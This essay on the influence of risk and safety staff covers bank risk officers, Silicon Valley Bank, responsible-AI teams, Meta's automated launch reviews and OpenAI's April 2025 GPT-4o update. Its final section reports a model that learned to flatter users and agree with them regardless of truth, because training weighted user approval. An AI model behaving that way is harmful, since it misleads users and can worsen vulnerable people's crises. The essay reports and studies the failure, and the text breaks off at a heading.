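Banks with more current or former financial executives on the board tended to do worse, though this was statistically significant in only some of the tests. Ellul and Yerramilli, by contrast, count financial experience on the risk committee as a strength. The two results are compatible, since one concerns the whole board and the other a single committee, but they suggest that experts can use their knowledge to take risks as well as to limit them.

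### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

A cautious bank may make fewer dangerous loans and also appoint a powerful risk officer. The officer would then get credit for preventing losses that the bank would have avoided anyway. But banks that plan to take large risks may also hire strong risk managers to handle them, and the figures would then understate how much risk managers help.

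Ellul and Yerramilli examined what banks did after Russia's financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most had weaker risk departments than other banks in the following years, and didn't catch up. If banks chose risk departments to match the risks they faced, these banks should have strengthened theirs most. The finding suggests a lasting difference in culture, which makes it more likely that cautious banks simply choose strong officers.

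One answer is to compare each bank with itself over time. A permanently cautious culture can't explain why a bank's tail risk falls after its index rises. The effect was largest in this comparison, at 13.2%. But a bank's caution can change. A new chief executive might cut risky lending and promote the risk officer in the same month.

To deal with that, the researchers looked for something that would raise a bank's index without otherwise affecting its losses. They used the average rise in the index among other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, reasoning that a bank tends to follow its peers when it organises its risk department, whatever its own appetite for risk. The part of each bank's index that this average predicted was still associated with lower tail risk from 2001 to 2010.

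This helps only if the peers' changes had no other connection with the bank's losses. That's debatable, because a 1999 law let banks expand into securities and insurance, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways. Their new risk departments could partly reflect new kinds of business, which would affect losses directly. A further test that accounted for each bank's past tail risk gave the same result.

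Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk are probably part of the explanation but cannot be all of it. Aebi and colleagues wrote that no valid instrument, the statistical term for such an outside influence, was available. They relied instead on having measured rank before the crisis, which rules out that the losses caused the differences in rank, but not that something else caused both.

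Even a perfect instrument might not show what happens when a reckless bank appoints a strong risk officer. In a later review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, Ellul (2015) argued that a strong risk function can restrain extreme losses when it fits the bank's business model and culture. An officer whom nobody in the bank wants may have a much smaller effect than one the bank chose.

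### Two banks with similar risk departments

*How do risk managers become influential* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) follows risk managers at two British banks over five years that included the crisis. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo), a shorter account, calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two risk departments had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's risk managers took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialities.

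An index of rank would not have shown this difference. Mikes and colleagues attribute it to four skills: finding new uses for one's expertise, making tools that spread it, working with colleagues, and explaining technical material to decision-makers. Saxon's risk managers were good at all four, while Anglo's were good at only some.

The academic study concentrates on toolmaking, where a tool can be as ordinary as a report or a planning method. If managers have to use the risk department's form to propose a new product, they will start to describe the product in the form's categories, and may drop a bad idea before any risk manager sees it. In Abbott's terms, the risk department has gained some control over diagnosis without winning an argument or getting a promotion. A safety team at an AI company would gain similar control if product engineers used its tests while designing a feature.

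Experts can also become dispensable once they have built a tool, as Huising's biosafety officers found after writing down their procedures. The other skills on the list probably help prevent this. People can use a finished manual without its author, but they still need risk managers who keep revising a tool and explaining its results.

Two banks are too few to show that influential risk managers reduce losses. A popular tool can also spread a bad assumption. One explanation of the 2008 crisis is that banks judged their risks from past experience and neglected events that seemed unlikely. If every trader at such a bank had used a risk department model that made the same mistake, the department would have been very influential and still wrong. Mikes, in *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, asks whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions" or "business partners". Partners may hear about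 plans earlier but find it harder to oppose plans they helped to shape.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its chief risk officer had stepped down in April 2022, and the bank took about eight months to appoint another. Interest rates rose sharply during those months and reduced the value of SVB's large holdings of long-term bonds. When the bank sold some of them at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

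SVB bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it still had a chief risk officer, so the vacancy does not explain why it owned them. A new officer in the summer of 2022 could have pressed the bank to raise capital, hedge against further rate rises or accept a smaller loss early. That might have saved the bank, but only if the chief executive and the board had listened.

The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised SVB, reviewed the bank's failure and reached four main findings. The bank's board and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did find problems, they did too little to make the bank fix them. Looser rules and a less assertive approach made supervision less effective.

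None of these findings is about the missing risk officer, but the Federal Reserve did treat weak governance as a cause. It faulted supervisors for underestimating "critical deficiencies in the firm's governance, liquidity, and interest rate risk management", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023). It also examined the bank's history back to 2017, long before the post fell vacant. On that evidence, the vacancy looks more like a symptom of poor management than a separate cause of the collapse.

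According to the review, SVB began to assume in April 2022 that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. This reduced its measured exposure to rising interest rates without changing its bonds or deposits. A risk officer with enough standing could have rejected the assumption. But SVB's risk officer stepped down that same month, and even a prompt replacement would probably have arrived too late to prevent the change.

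SVB might have scored well on an index of rank. It had a chief risk officer when it filed its annual reports for both 2021 and 2022, so an index based on those reports could have missed the gap. According to the bank's proxy statement, the board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. Frequent meetings count as a strength in Ellul and Yerramilli's index, but a committee may meet often because the bank is in trouble.

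Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervision had strayed from the central financial risks and come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting". The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess both future risks and financial indicators. Examiners who assess how a bank's risk department is organised have less time to examine its bonds.

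### The demand for stature

Since the 2008 crisis, bank supervisors have asked banks to give their risk departments "stature". The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, used the word in its 2015 governance principles. In practice, it wants the chief risk officer to have direct access to the board, take part in decisions on matters such as strategy and new products, and have no responsibility for a business that earns revenue. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. The bank should disclose a dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

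The Basel Committee's demands cover several of the signs of standing set out earlier, including a place in decisions and a route past the chief executive. They do not include a general authority to stop decisions, so a risk officer who has everything the committee asks for can still be overruled on a particular loan or trade.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 similarly has the chief risk officer of a large bank report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, according to *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*. Aebi and colleagues would prefer that the officer report only to the board. A 2018 law raised the size at which a bank must have a risk committee to $50 billion in assets. The rules still applied to SVB, which had more than $200 billion, but they did not stop it from going eight months without a chief risk officer.

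The usual objection is that a bank can meet such demands on paper. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* says banks may comply but treat the committee and the officer as "nothing more than a nuisance". Bugalla, Kallman and Narvaez, in *CROs*, accept that the American rules provide a sound structure, but argue that no regulation can prescribe constructive discussion between executives and the board. Bugalla runs a risk management consultancy, so he has some stake in saying that rules alone are not enough, though SVB's record supports him.

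Ellul and Yerramilli found a link between their index and tail risk, which suggests that rank is not always for show. But nearly all their data come from before the Dodd-Frank Act, when a bank's decision to give its risk manager a high rank revealed something about the bank. Once the law requires every large bank to have a senior risk officer, the filings no longer show which banks want one. Rules that require safety roles at AI companies could have the same effect.

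Some regulatory demands may still change behaviour. *Risk governance* examines American banks that, after regulators intervened, adopted "risk appetite" practices, in which boards set out how much risk they are willing to take. It found that the practices were closely associated with both performance and extreme losses, and that banks that adopted them had significantly better headline performance. Better-run banks may have adopted them sooner, so the association may not be causal. Still, a written limit gives a risk officer a definite rule to enforce, and a trader who wants to exceed it has to justify the exception. The limit works only if the bank acts when someone exceeds it. From 2017, SVB repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate exposure.

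## Responsible-AI teams and Meta's transfer of risk review to product teams

Bank supervisors want a large bank's chief risk officer to have direct access to the board. Technology companies faced no comparable demand when they began hiring people to look for harms from their AI products, such as a model working worse for one ethnic group than for another. These employees were safety staff, usually on a "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" team, but they worked mainly on problems such as fairness and harmful content, not on weapons or loss of control. Academics who interviewed about fifty people in this field around 2022 and 2023 found that the interviewees could advise on a launch but seldom stop one.

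Meta's launch reviewers had more power because new features needed their approval. In 2025 the company began handing most of those decisions to software and to the product teams the reviewers had been checking.

### Advice without authority

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees described the product teams they dealt with as mostly agreeable. But they had no authority to require changes, and even a friendly team could ignore them, so they had to persuade teams one at a time. Dave (a pseudonym), who worked on trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a team and try to get that person to attend when he presented his results.

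Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the money. Ethics staff sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for a fairness test or a relabelled dataset. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when a major change would delay the launch. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, remembered people saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch," but did not remember any hostility.

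Companies also judged teams by a few numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had no comparable measure. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, worked on a team that was supposed to show when slowing the product down would cost less than leaving it alone. He didn't think he saw anyone find such evidence while he was there. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch. When ethics staff offered a tool that measured fairness, some engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

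James had three different bosses in a three-month internship. Frequent reorganisations are particularly bad for people whose influence depends on personal relationships. An ethics adviser whose main ally moves to another division may have to rebuild that influence, whereas a bank's risk officer keeps a title and a mandate when the chief executive changes.

People who raised problems could also put themselves at risk. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who had to tell a team to cancel a launch, and he would have had no protection if he did. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds faced the greatest risk and often felt the most obliged to speak up.

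For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Five of the companies sold mainly to other businesses and three ran social media. The interviews took place between February and July 2023. Many of the teams sat inside product or engineering divisions, alongside the groups that build internal tools. One interviewee's team had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so its job was to "go out and find the products to work with".

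Much of their work was finding out which models the company had and who was responsible for them, inventing ways to measure harm, and building tools that other teams could reuse. They had far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because a fix, unlike a measurement, may delay a launch or remove a feature that the product team wants to sell. One scientist joined a major project three months before its launch and learned that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

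Some ethics staff had trouble even taking measurements. One interviewee's team could not access a version of the product that matched what customers would use, and had to write programs to collect its output. Interviewees said that staff at several companies already knew about the faults that dominated the news after generative AI products were released, but that fixing them had not been a priority.

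This is what Abbott calls an advisory settlement, and the advisers had no stop authority. Not all of them objected. Several told Ahlawat and colleagues that their job was to provide good information and that product managers should make the final decision, since they also had to consider cost and usefulness. That view is reasonable when the question is how much accuracy to give up for fairness, but less convincing when the people harmed are not customers and the product manager has a launch date to meet.

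### What got results

The most reliable way to change a product was to find a law that required the change. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that if a single lawyer called something a regulatory requirement, this would override any amount of disagreement from executives. So lawyers held the stop authority at these companies. Similarly, Boeing engineers' concerns about the 737 MAX had no effect because they matched no rule.

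Ethics staff also presented their concerns as ordinary product faults. Kate, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make something better. Arriving early, while a team was still choosing a design, helped. During crises and tense periods such as elections, companies briefly gave ethics staff much more control over products, and some of the work they did in those periods became permanent projects.

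Another method was to build the concern into tools that engineers already used. One company's ethics team added a fairness measure to the platform for A/B tests, where it appeared next to the business results. The influential risk managers at the British bank Saxon had spread their expertise in a similar way. But engineers could ignore the new measure, and one interviewee said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

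A few companies went further and made an ethics review part of every release. Some reviews were optional at first, and staff went from team to team asking people to take part. These reviews became compulsory once senior leaders supported them, and named individuals then had to approve each stage. This is closer to a division of labour than to an advisory role, although the scientist with three months to go worked at a company that had such procedures.

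Each of these methods left some problems out. A legal argument works only where there is a law, or where one seems likely. An argument from product quality favours problems that affect many users, and one engineer struggled to interest a product team in local civic content because so few people saw it. A manager said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

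### How far to trust the interviews

Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own lack of power. Employees in many departments think the company should listen to them more, and those with a grievance may be more willing to talk to researchers, so the interviews may overstate the problem. But Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the people with the worst experiences may have stayed silent. Both groups of researchers found interviewees partly through LinkedIn and referrals, which tend to lead to people who know one another.

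Ali and colleagues talked to four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. One of them, a director, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that a small team could not audit every product, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at work. It is hard for a team to influence people who don't know it exists, though six acquaintances are too small a sample to generalise from.

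Neither study compared harm from products that had an ethics review with harm from products that didn't, and some of the advice that product managers rejected may have been bad. The interviews also date from a time when generative AI was just reaching products and several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees were losing their jobs. The smallest company in Ali and colleagues' sample had about 6,000 employees, while OpenAI and Anthropic each had fewer than 800 in 2023. Safety staff may start with more sympathy from leaders at a company whose founders talk about catastrophe, but they will still need time, data and permission to delay a launch.

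### Meta's reviewers before 2025

For years, teams of reviewers checked whether planned changes to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. According to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report, people did almost all of this work, and they had to approve each update before it went out to billions of users. The reviewers therefore had stop authority, at least formally, while few of the ethics staff in the interview studies had comparable authority.

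Employees told Allyn and Bond that Meta's products had to go through privacy review because of the company's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Meta later broke the agreement. Under a second settlement, in 2019, it paid $5 billion and accepted independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The settlement also led Meta to move an executive, Michel Protti, into a new post in charge of product privacy.

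Six years later Protti was in charge of the automation. In a March 2025 post to staff, he wrote that Meta was "empowering product teams". Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained showed that the company expected to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm it had met these requirements and launch.

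| Step | Before | Under the 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether people review the project | People reviewed projects by default | The product team decides in most cases |
| Diagnosing the risks | Human reviewers | An AI system, using the product team's answers |
| Confirming that the product is ready | Human reviewers | The product team |
| Allowing the launch | Human reviewers | The product team, once it has confirmed that it met the requirements |

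The software identifies risks from the product team's answers to a questionnaire. If the team has not noticed that a feature reveals where users live, it will not mention this, and the software may miss the risk. A human reviewer might have asked about it, particularly after seeing another team make the same mistake a month earlier. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues that a good assessment takes several kinds of expertise and an understanding of who will use the product and whom it will affect.

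Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company does not evaluate them mainly on privacy. It does evaluate them on how quickly they launch products, among other things. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

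There is also a good case for the change. According to Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and its experts often spent hours collecting information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. Many of those reviews must have concerned small changes that needed no debate. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought that automation could cut duplicated work if people kept a check on it. Software can also apply the same standard to every team. Protti says it can now examine proposals and code while engineers are still writing them, which would solve one of the ethics staff's most common problems, that teams came to them too late.

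### Who decides that a case is novel?

Meta told its critics that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues". This division would be sensible if it were clear at the start which cases were routine. But deciding that a case is routine is itself a judgment about risk, and probably the most important one, because it determines whether an expert sees the project. Allyn and Bond reported that under the 2025 plan, the product team would decide whether to send projects involving new risks to human reviewers.

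A product team is poorly placed to judge whether its feature poses a new risk. It knows the feature better than any reviewer does, but has seen few of the other projects it would need for comparison. It also has a reason to decide that the risk isn't new, since a manual review takes longer than an instant decision. Boeing's staff had a similar reason to describe the 737 MAX's new software as an addition to an existing system. Even an honest team can get this wrong, because most features resemble an earlier one in some way, and a team in a hurry will notice the resemblance before the differences.

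Protti's 2026 account gives people a larger role than the 2025 slide did. In most cases AI makes a "first pass", while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and consequential problems. He also writes that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default", but does not explain who identifies a novel case. Software would have to recognise problems it was not designed to look for, while experts would need to see at least a summary of every project, and reading those summaries would take up much of the time that automation saved.

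Even a low error rate would matter at Meta's size. Suppose the company reviews 20,000 projects a year and automates 90% of the reviews. If 1% of those 18,000 projects needed an expert and didn't get one, that would be 180 a year, or about one every two days. Most might do no harm, but the internal documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, where one serious mistake can affect many people.

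Meta said in 2025 that it was auditing automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Such audits could work well, depending on how the auditors choose projects and what they examine. An auditor who looks only at the questionnaire may agree with the software's decision without noticing that the answers were wrong. It would be better to give experts a random sample of routine projects and access to the products, without telling them what the software had decided. If 1% of automated approvals had missed a serious risk, a random sample of 300 approvals would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those mistakes. The auditors would also need the power to withdraw a feature, since it would already have users by the time they reviewed it.

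The European Union may provide a comparison, because the internal documents suggested that Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and data there, where rules for online platforms are stricter. If reviewers in Ireland regularly caught problems that the automated process had passed elsewhere, that would be good evidence that human reviewers still mattered. If they caught few, that would support Meta's position, unless they had come to rely on the same software.

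### Cuts to the risk staff, and Meta in 2026

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation. Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cited a New York Times report. In a memo to staff, Protti said that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent, automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. The share of reviewers who lost their jobs can't be calculated without knowing how many Meta had before.

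Meta moved decisions to product teams in the spring and cut the reviewers in the autumn, so the reviewers' falling numbers look more like a result of their lost authority than its cause. Allyn and Bond point to other pressures at the time, including competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap, and a new emphasis on less restricted speech. Any of these could have led executives to want faster launches, whatever the mix of engineers and reviewers on staff. The cuts do make the change harder to reverse, because Meta would have to hire and train new reviewers before people could review half of all projects again.

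Larger cuts followed in May 2026, when Meta laid off 10% of a workforce of roughly 78,000. The teams affected included cybersecurity and the integrity staff who remove harmful content, according to VCPost (2026). *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta had also considered shrinking some teams by up to 60% and giving their work to AI agents, but cancelled a second round of layoffs when the agents did less than it had hoped. This shows that Meta could overestimate how much of its employees' work AI could do, though it doesn't show that the risk-review software was failing too.

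The results are easier to check in content moderation, where Meta decides whether posts and videos break its rules. Meta has automated both this work and the separate task of reviewing features before launch. Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some moderation groups had become "skeleton teams" after losing half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, 2026). Meta answered that in its own tests the newer AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people (Bot Mutiny, *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns*, 2026).

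That would be a modest improvement. If the AI also made 15% more decisions than people had, the total number of mistakes would be the same as before. The kinds of mistakes could also change without affecting the average, for example if the AI did better on spam and worse on political speech in a less common language. Launch reviews are harder to score than moderators' decisions on posts, which can be compared with a second opinion the same day. The harm from a badly designed feature may take years to appear and have several causes.

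In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that passed 10 million downloads within about two months. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts by Meta employees reporting faults in it. Muse told one employee the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it and feared the accounts were someone else's. It reminded another to answer her sister on the encrypted messaging app Signal, though she didn't recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague had found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

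Muse was new and important enough that experts may well have examined it, and human reviewers miss things too, so these faults don't prove that automated review failed. But the notification setting is a useful test of the 2025 scheme. Someone on the product team presumably chose it and may have thought of it as a convenience. The software could have flagged it as a privacy risk only if the questionnaire included a question about notifications, or if someone on the team realised that notifications can contain other people's private messages.

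## OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update: user tests against expert testers

In April 2025, expert testers at OpenAI said that something felt wrong about a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. Within days the company withdrew it for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right.

Few launch decisions at an AI company are as well documented as this one. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

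### What changed in training

OpenAI updated GPT-4o with further training, partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the company scores them on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight given to each signal strongly affects which answers the model learns to give.

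The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.86 to 0.72. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.74, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

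### The decision to launch

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in these tests preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off.

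The testers had no measurements to support them. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process included no test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. The testers therefore had an advisory role, and like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, they would have had to prove a fault without data.

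OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

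### Where the accounts differ

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What testers noticed | Some disliked the tone and style or felt the model was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and created a Slack channel about sycophancy |
| Cause of the fault | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
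| The restored version | Had "more balanced responses" | Was also sycophantic |

The most important difference between the accounts is how specific the warning was. Engineers can do little with a report that a model feels off, but they could check a report that it flatters people in a day or two. Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Slack channel may have been part of that discussion without being a formal objection to HH. Each side also had a reason to shade its account, since OpenAI looks better if the warning was vague and employees look better if it was clear.

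The restored version was still sycophantic, though less so than HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the newspaper's account of it when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back only as far as the late March version because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Most of these cases probably involved versions other than HH, which was available for only a few days.

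Neither account names the person who made the final decision. Nick Turley, who was overseeing the update, had joined OpenAI in 2022 after product jobs at Dropbox and Instacart. Early in 2023 OpenAI hired an outside company to measure how often people used ChatGPT, a decision Turley said was controversial. OpenAI had previously judged its work by whether researchers' demonstrations impressed people, and he recalled colleagues asking why it would matter if anyone used ChatGPT. Two years later, the rate at which users came back had become an important measure of success.

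This is good evidence that new kinds of staff can change what a company accepts as evidence, but weaker evidence that they caused this launch. OpenAI also had investors to satisfy and competitors to beat, and a company without product engineers might still have wanted to release the model its users preferred.

### What an A/B test can show

An A/B test is very good at showing which version people prefer on average during the trial. Because the company assigns users to each version at random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the product. Engineers can use it to find out whether a new version crashes more often or makes more people give up on a task.

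The user tests were misleading about sycophancy because people often like flattery and give a more flattering model better ratings. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, though a longer one might have helped if people got tired of the praise. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

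Daily use is just as ambiguous. In autumn 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more, but a rise in daily use could still be bad news. A spokesperson for OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but the number includes both people who found the answers helpful and people who were becoming dependent on them.

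### Harms too rare for the trial

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report that a new operation has caused no deaths so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a formula often called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level.

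The 3 comes from asking how common an event could be and still have a 5% chance of never appearing. If it affects each person with probability *p*, the chance that it affects none of *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This equals 5% when *np* is about 3.

OpenAI said only that it tested the update on a small number of users. Suppose there were 100,000 and none came to serious harm. The true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which would be 15,000 people among 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), published on 31 March, gave that user figure, and the company repeated it after withdrawing the update. The figure may have been too low by then. Nolan (2025) reported in mid-April that Altman had suggested one in ten people worldwide used OpenAI's systems, or roughly 800 million, which would raise the estimate of people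 harmed to 24,000. In early 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, which would raise it to more than 27,000.

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can lead to bad decisions, and recommends combining the data with everything else that is known. At OpenAI, that would have included the testers' unease and the company's new practice of rewarding the model for pleasing people.

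The rule also depends on someone noticing the harm. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5 that August, the company examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, about 70 people in a trial of 100,000 would show such signs, which is enough to find.

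Finding users with these symptoms would not have shown whether the new model made anyone worse, because some people have the symptoms whatever chatbot they use. Suppose 70 people in a group of 100,000 had them with the old version, and the new version raised that number by a fifth, to 84. Chance alone often produces a gap of 14 between two groups of that size. OpenAI would need about 600,000 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the increase. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 70,000 more people with these symptoms.

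### Error budgets

Software companies have a way to make caution binding on product teams. Google's product developers benefit from quick releases, while its reliability engineers, who keep services running, benefit from slower ones. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's guide to reliability engineering, observes that any informal balance between the two groups may reflect only who negotiates better. Google therefore gives a service an error budget, which is an agreed amount of failure.

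A service with a target of working 99.9% of the time can fail for 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. While some of this error budget remains, developers can release what they like. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out what happens when an imaginary game service has used up its budget over the previous four weeks. The team halts every release except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Anyone who disputes the calculation can take it to the chief technology officer.

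Under such a policy, a reliability engineer does not have to persuade anyone that the next release is dangerous. Developers also become more careful on their own, because an outage this week may block a launch next week. Google notes that this works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches. But product managers still set the reliability target, and a team that has trouble launching new features may decide to loosen it.

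HH would have used none of this budget, because it answered promptly and without errors. The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's explanation read like a good outage report, "except here the incident in question was an AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI could have set a budget for flattery by scoring a sample of conversations every day and halting personality updates when too many failed. This would have required a sycophancy test, which OpenAI lacked, and it would have caught common, mild flattery much more reliably than a rare crisis.

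An error budget also treats failures as interchangeable and tolerable in small numbers, which suits a page that fails to load but works on the second try. Google's guide shows the limit of this approach with an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to appear, engineers should fix the fault quickly, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, taking down the whole service would be appropriate. OpenAI could not undo what people had done on the new model's advice, even though it could restore an old model in a day.

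### False alarms

OpenAI's decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Expert testers can dislike a change simply because it is unfamiliar. Their warning about this update became famous because it was right, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often they objected to updates that turned out to be harmless.

Even good testers will raise many false alarms if bad updates are rare. Suppose five updates in 100 have a serious fault, and testers object to four of those five but also to a fifth of the sound ones. They will raise 23 objections, 19 of them mistaken. A company that cancelled every update its testers objected to would lose many good updates. Delaying updates can also cause problems. Google Cloud (2018) warns that when developers keep working during a release freeze, unreleased changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases afterwards.

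But in the same example, an objection raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to about 17%, which justifies a closer look but not cancelling the update. OpenAI presented its choice as launching or withholding the model, but it could have waited a few days. Testers could have described a few hundred bad plans to both HH and the existing version and compared how much praise each gave. If Model Behavior had already identified sycophancy, as the newspaper's sources suggest, the company knew to test for it.

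Users' later reactions also give the defence some support. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and experts agreed it was safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Experts can be wrong about how much warmth is good for people, and a company that ignored its users would probably make a worse product. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

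### What OpenAI changed

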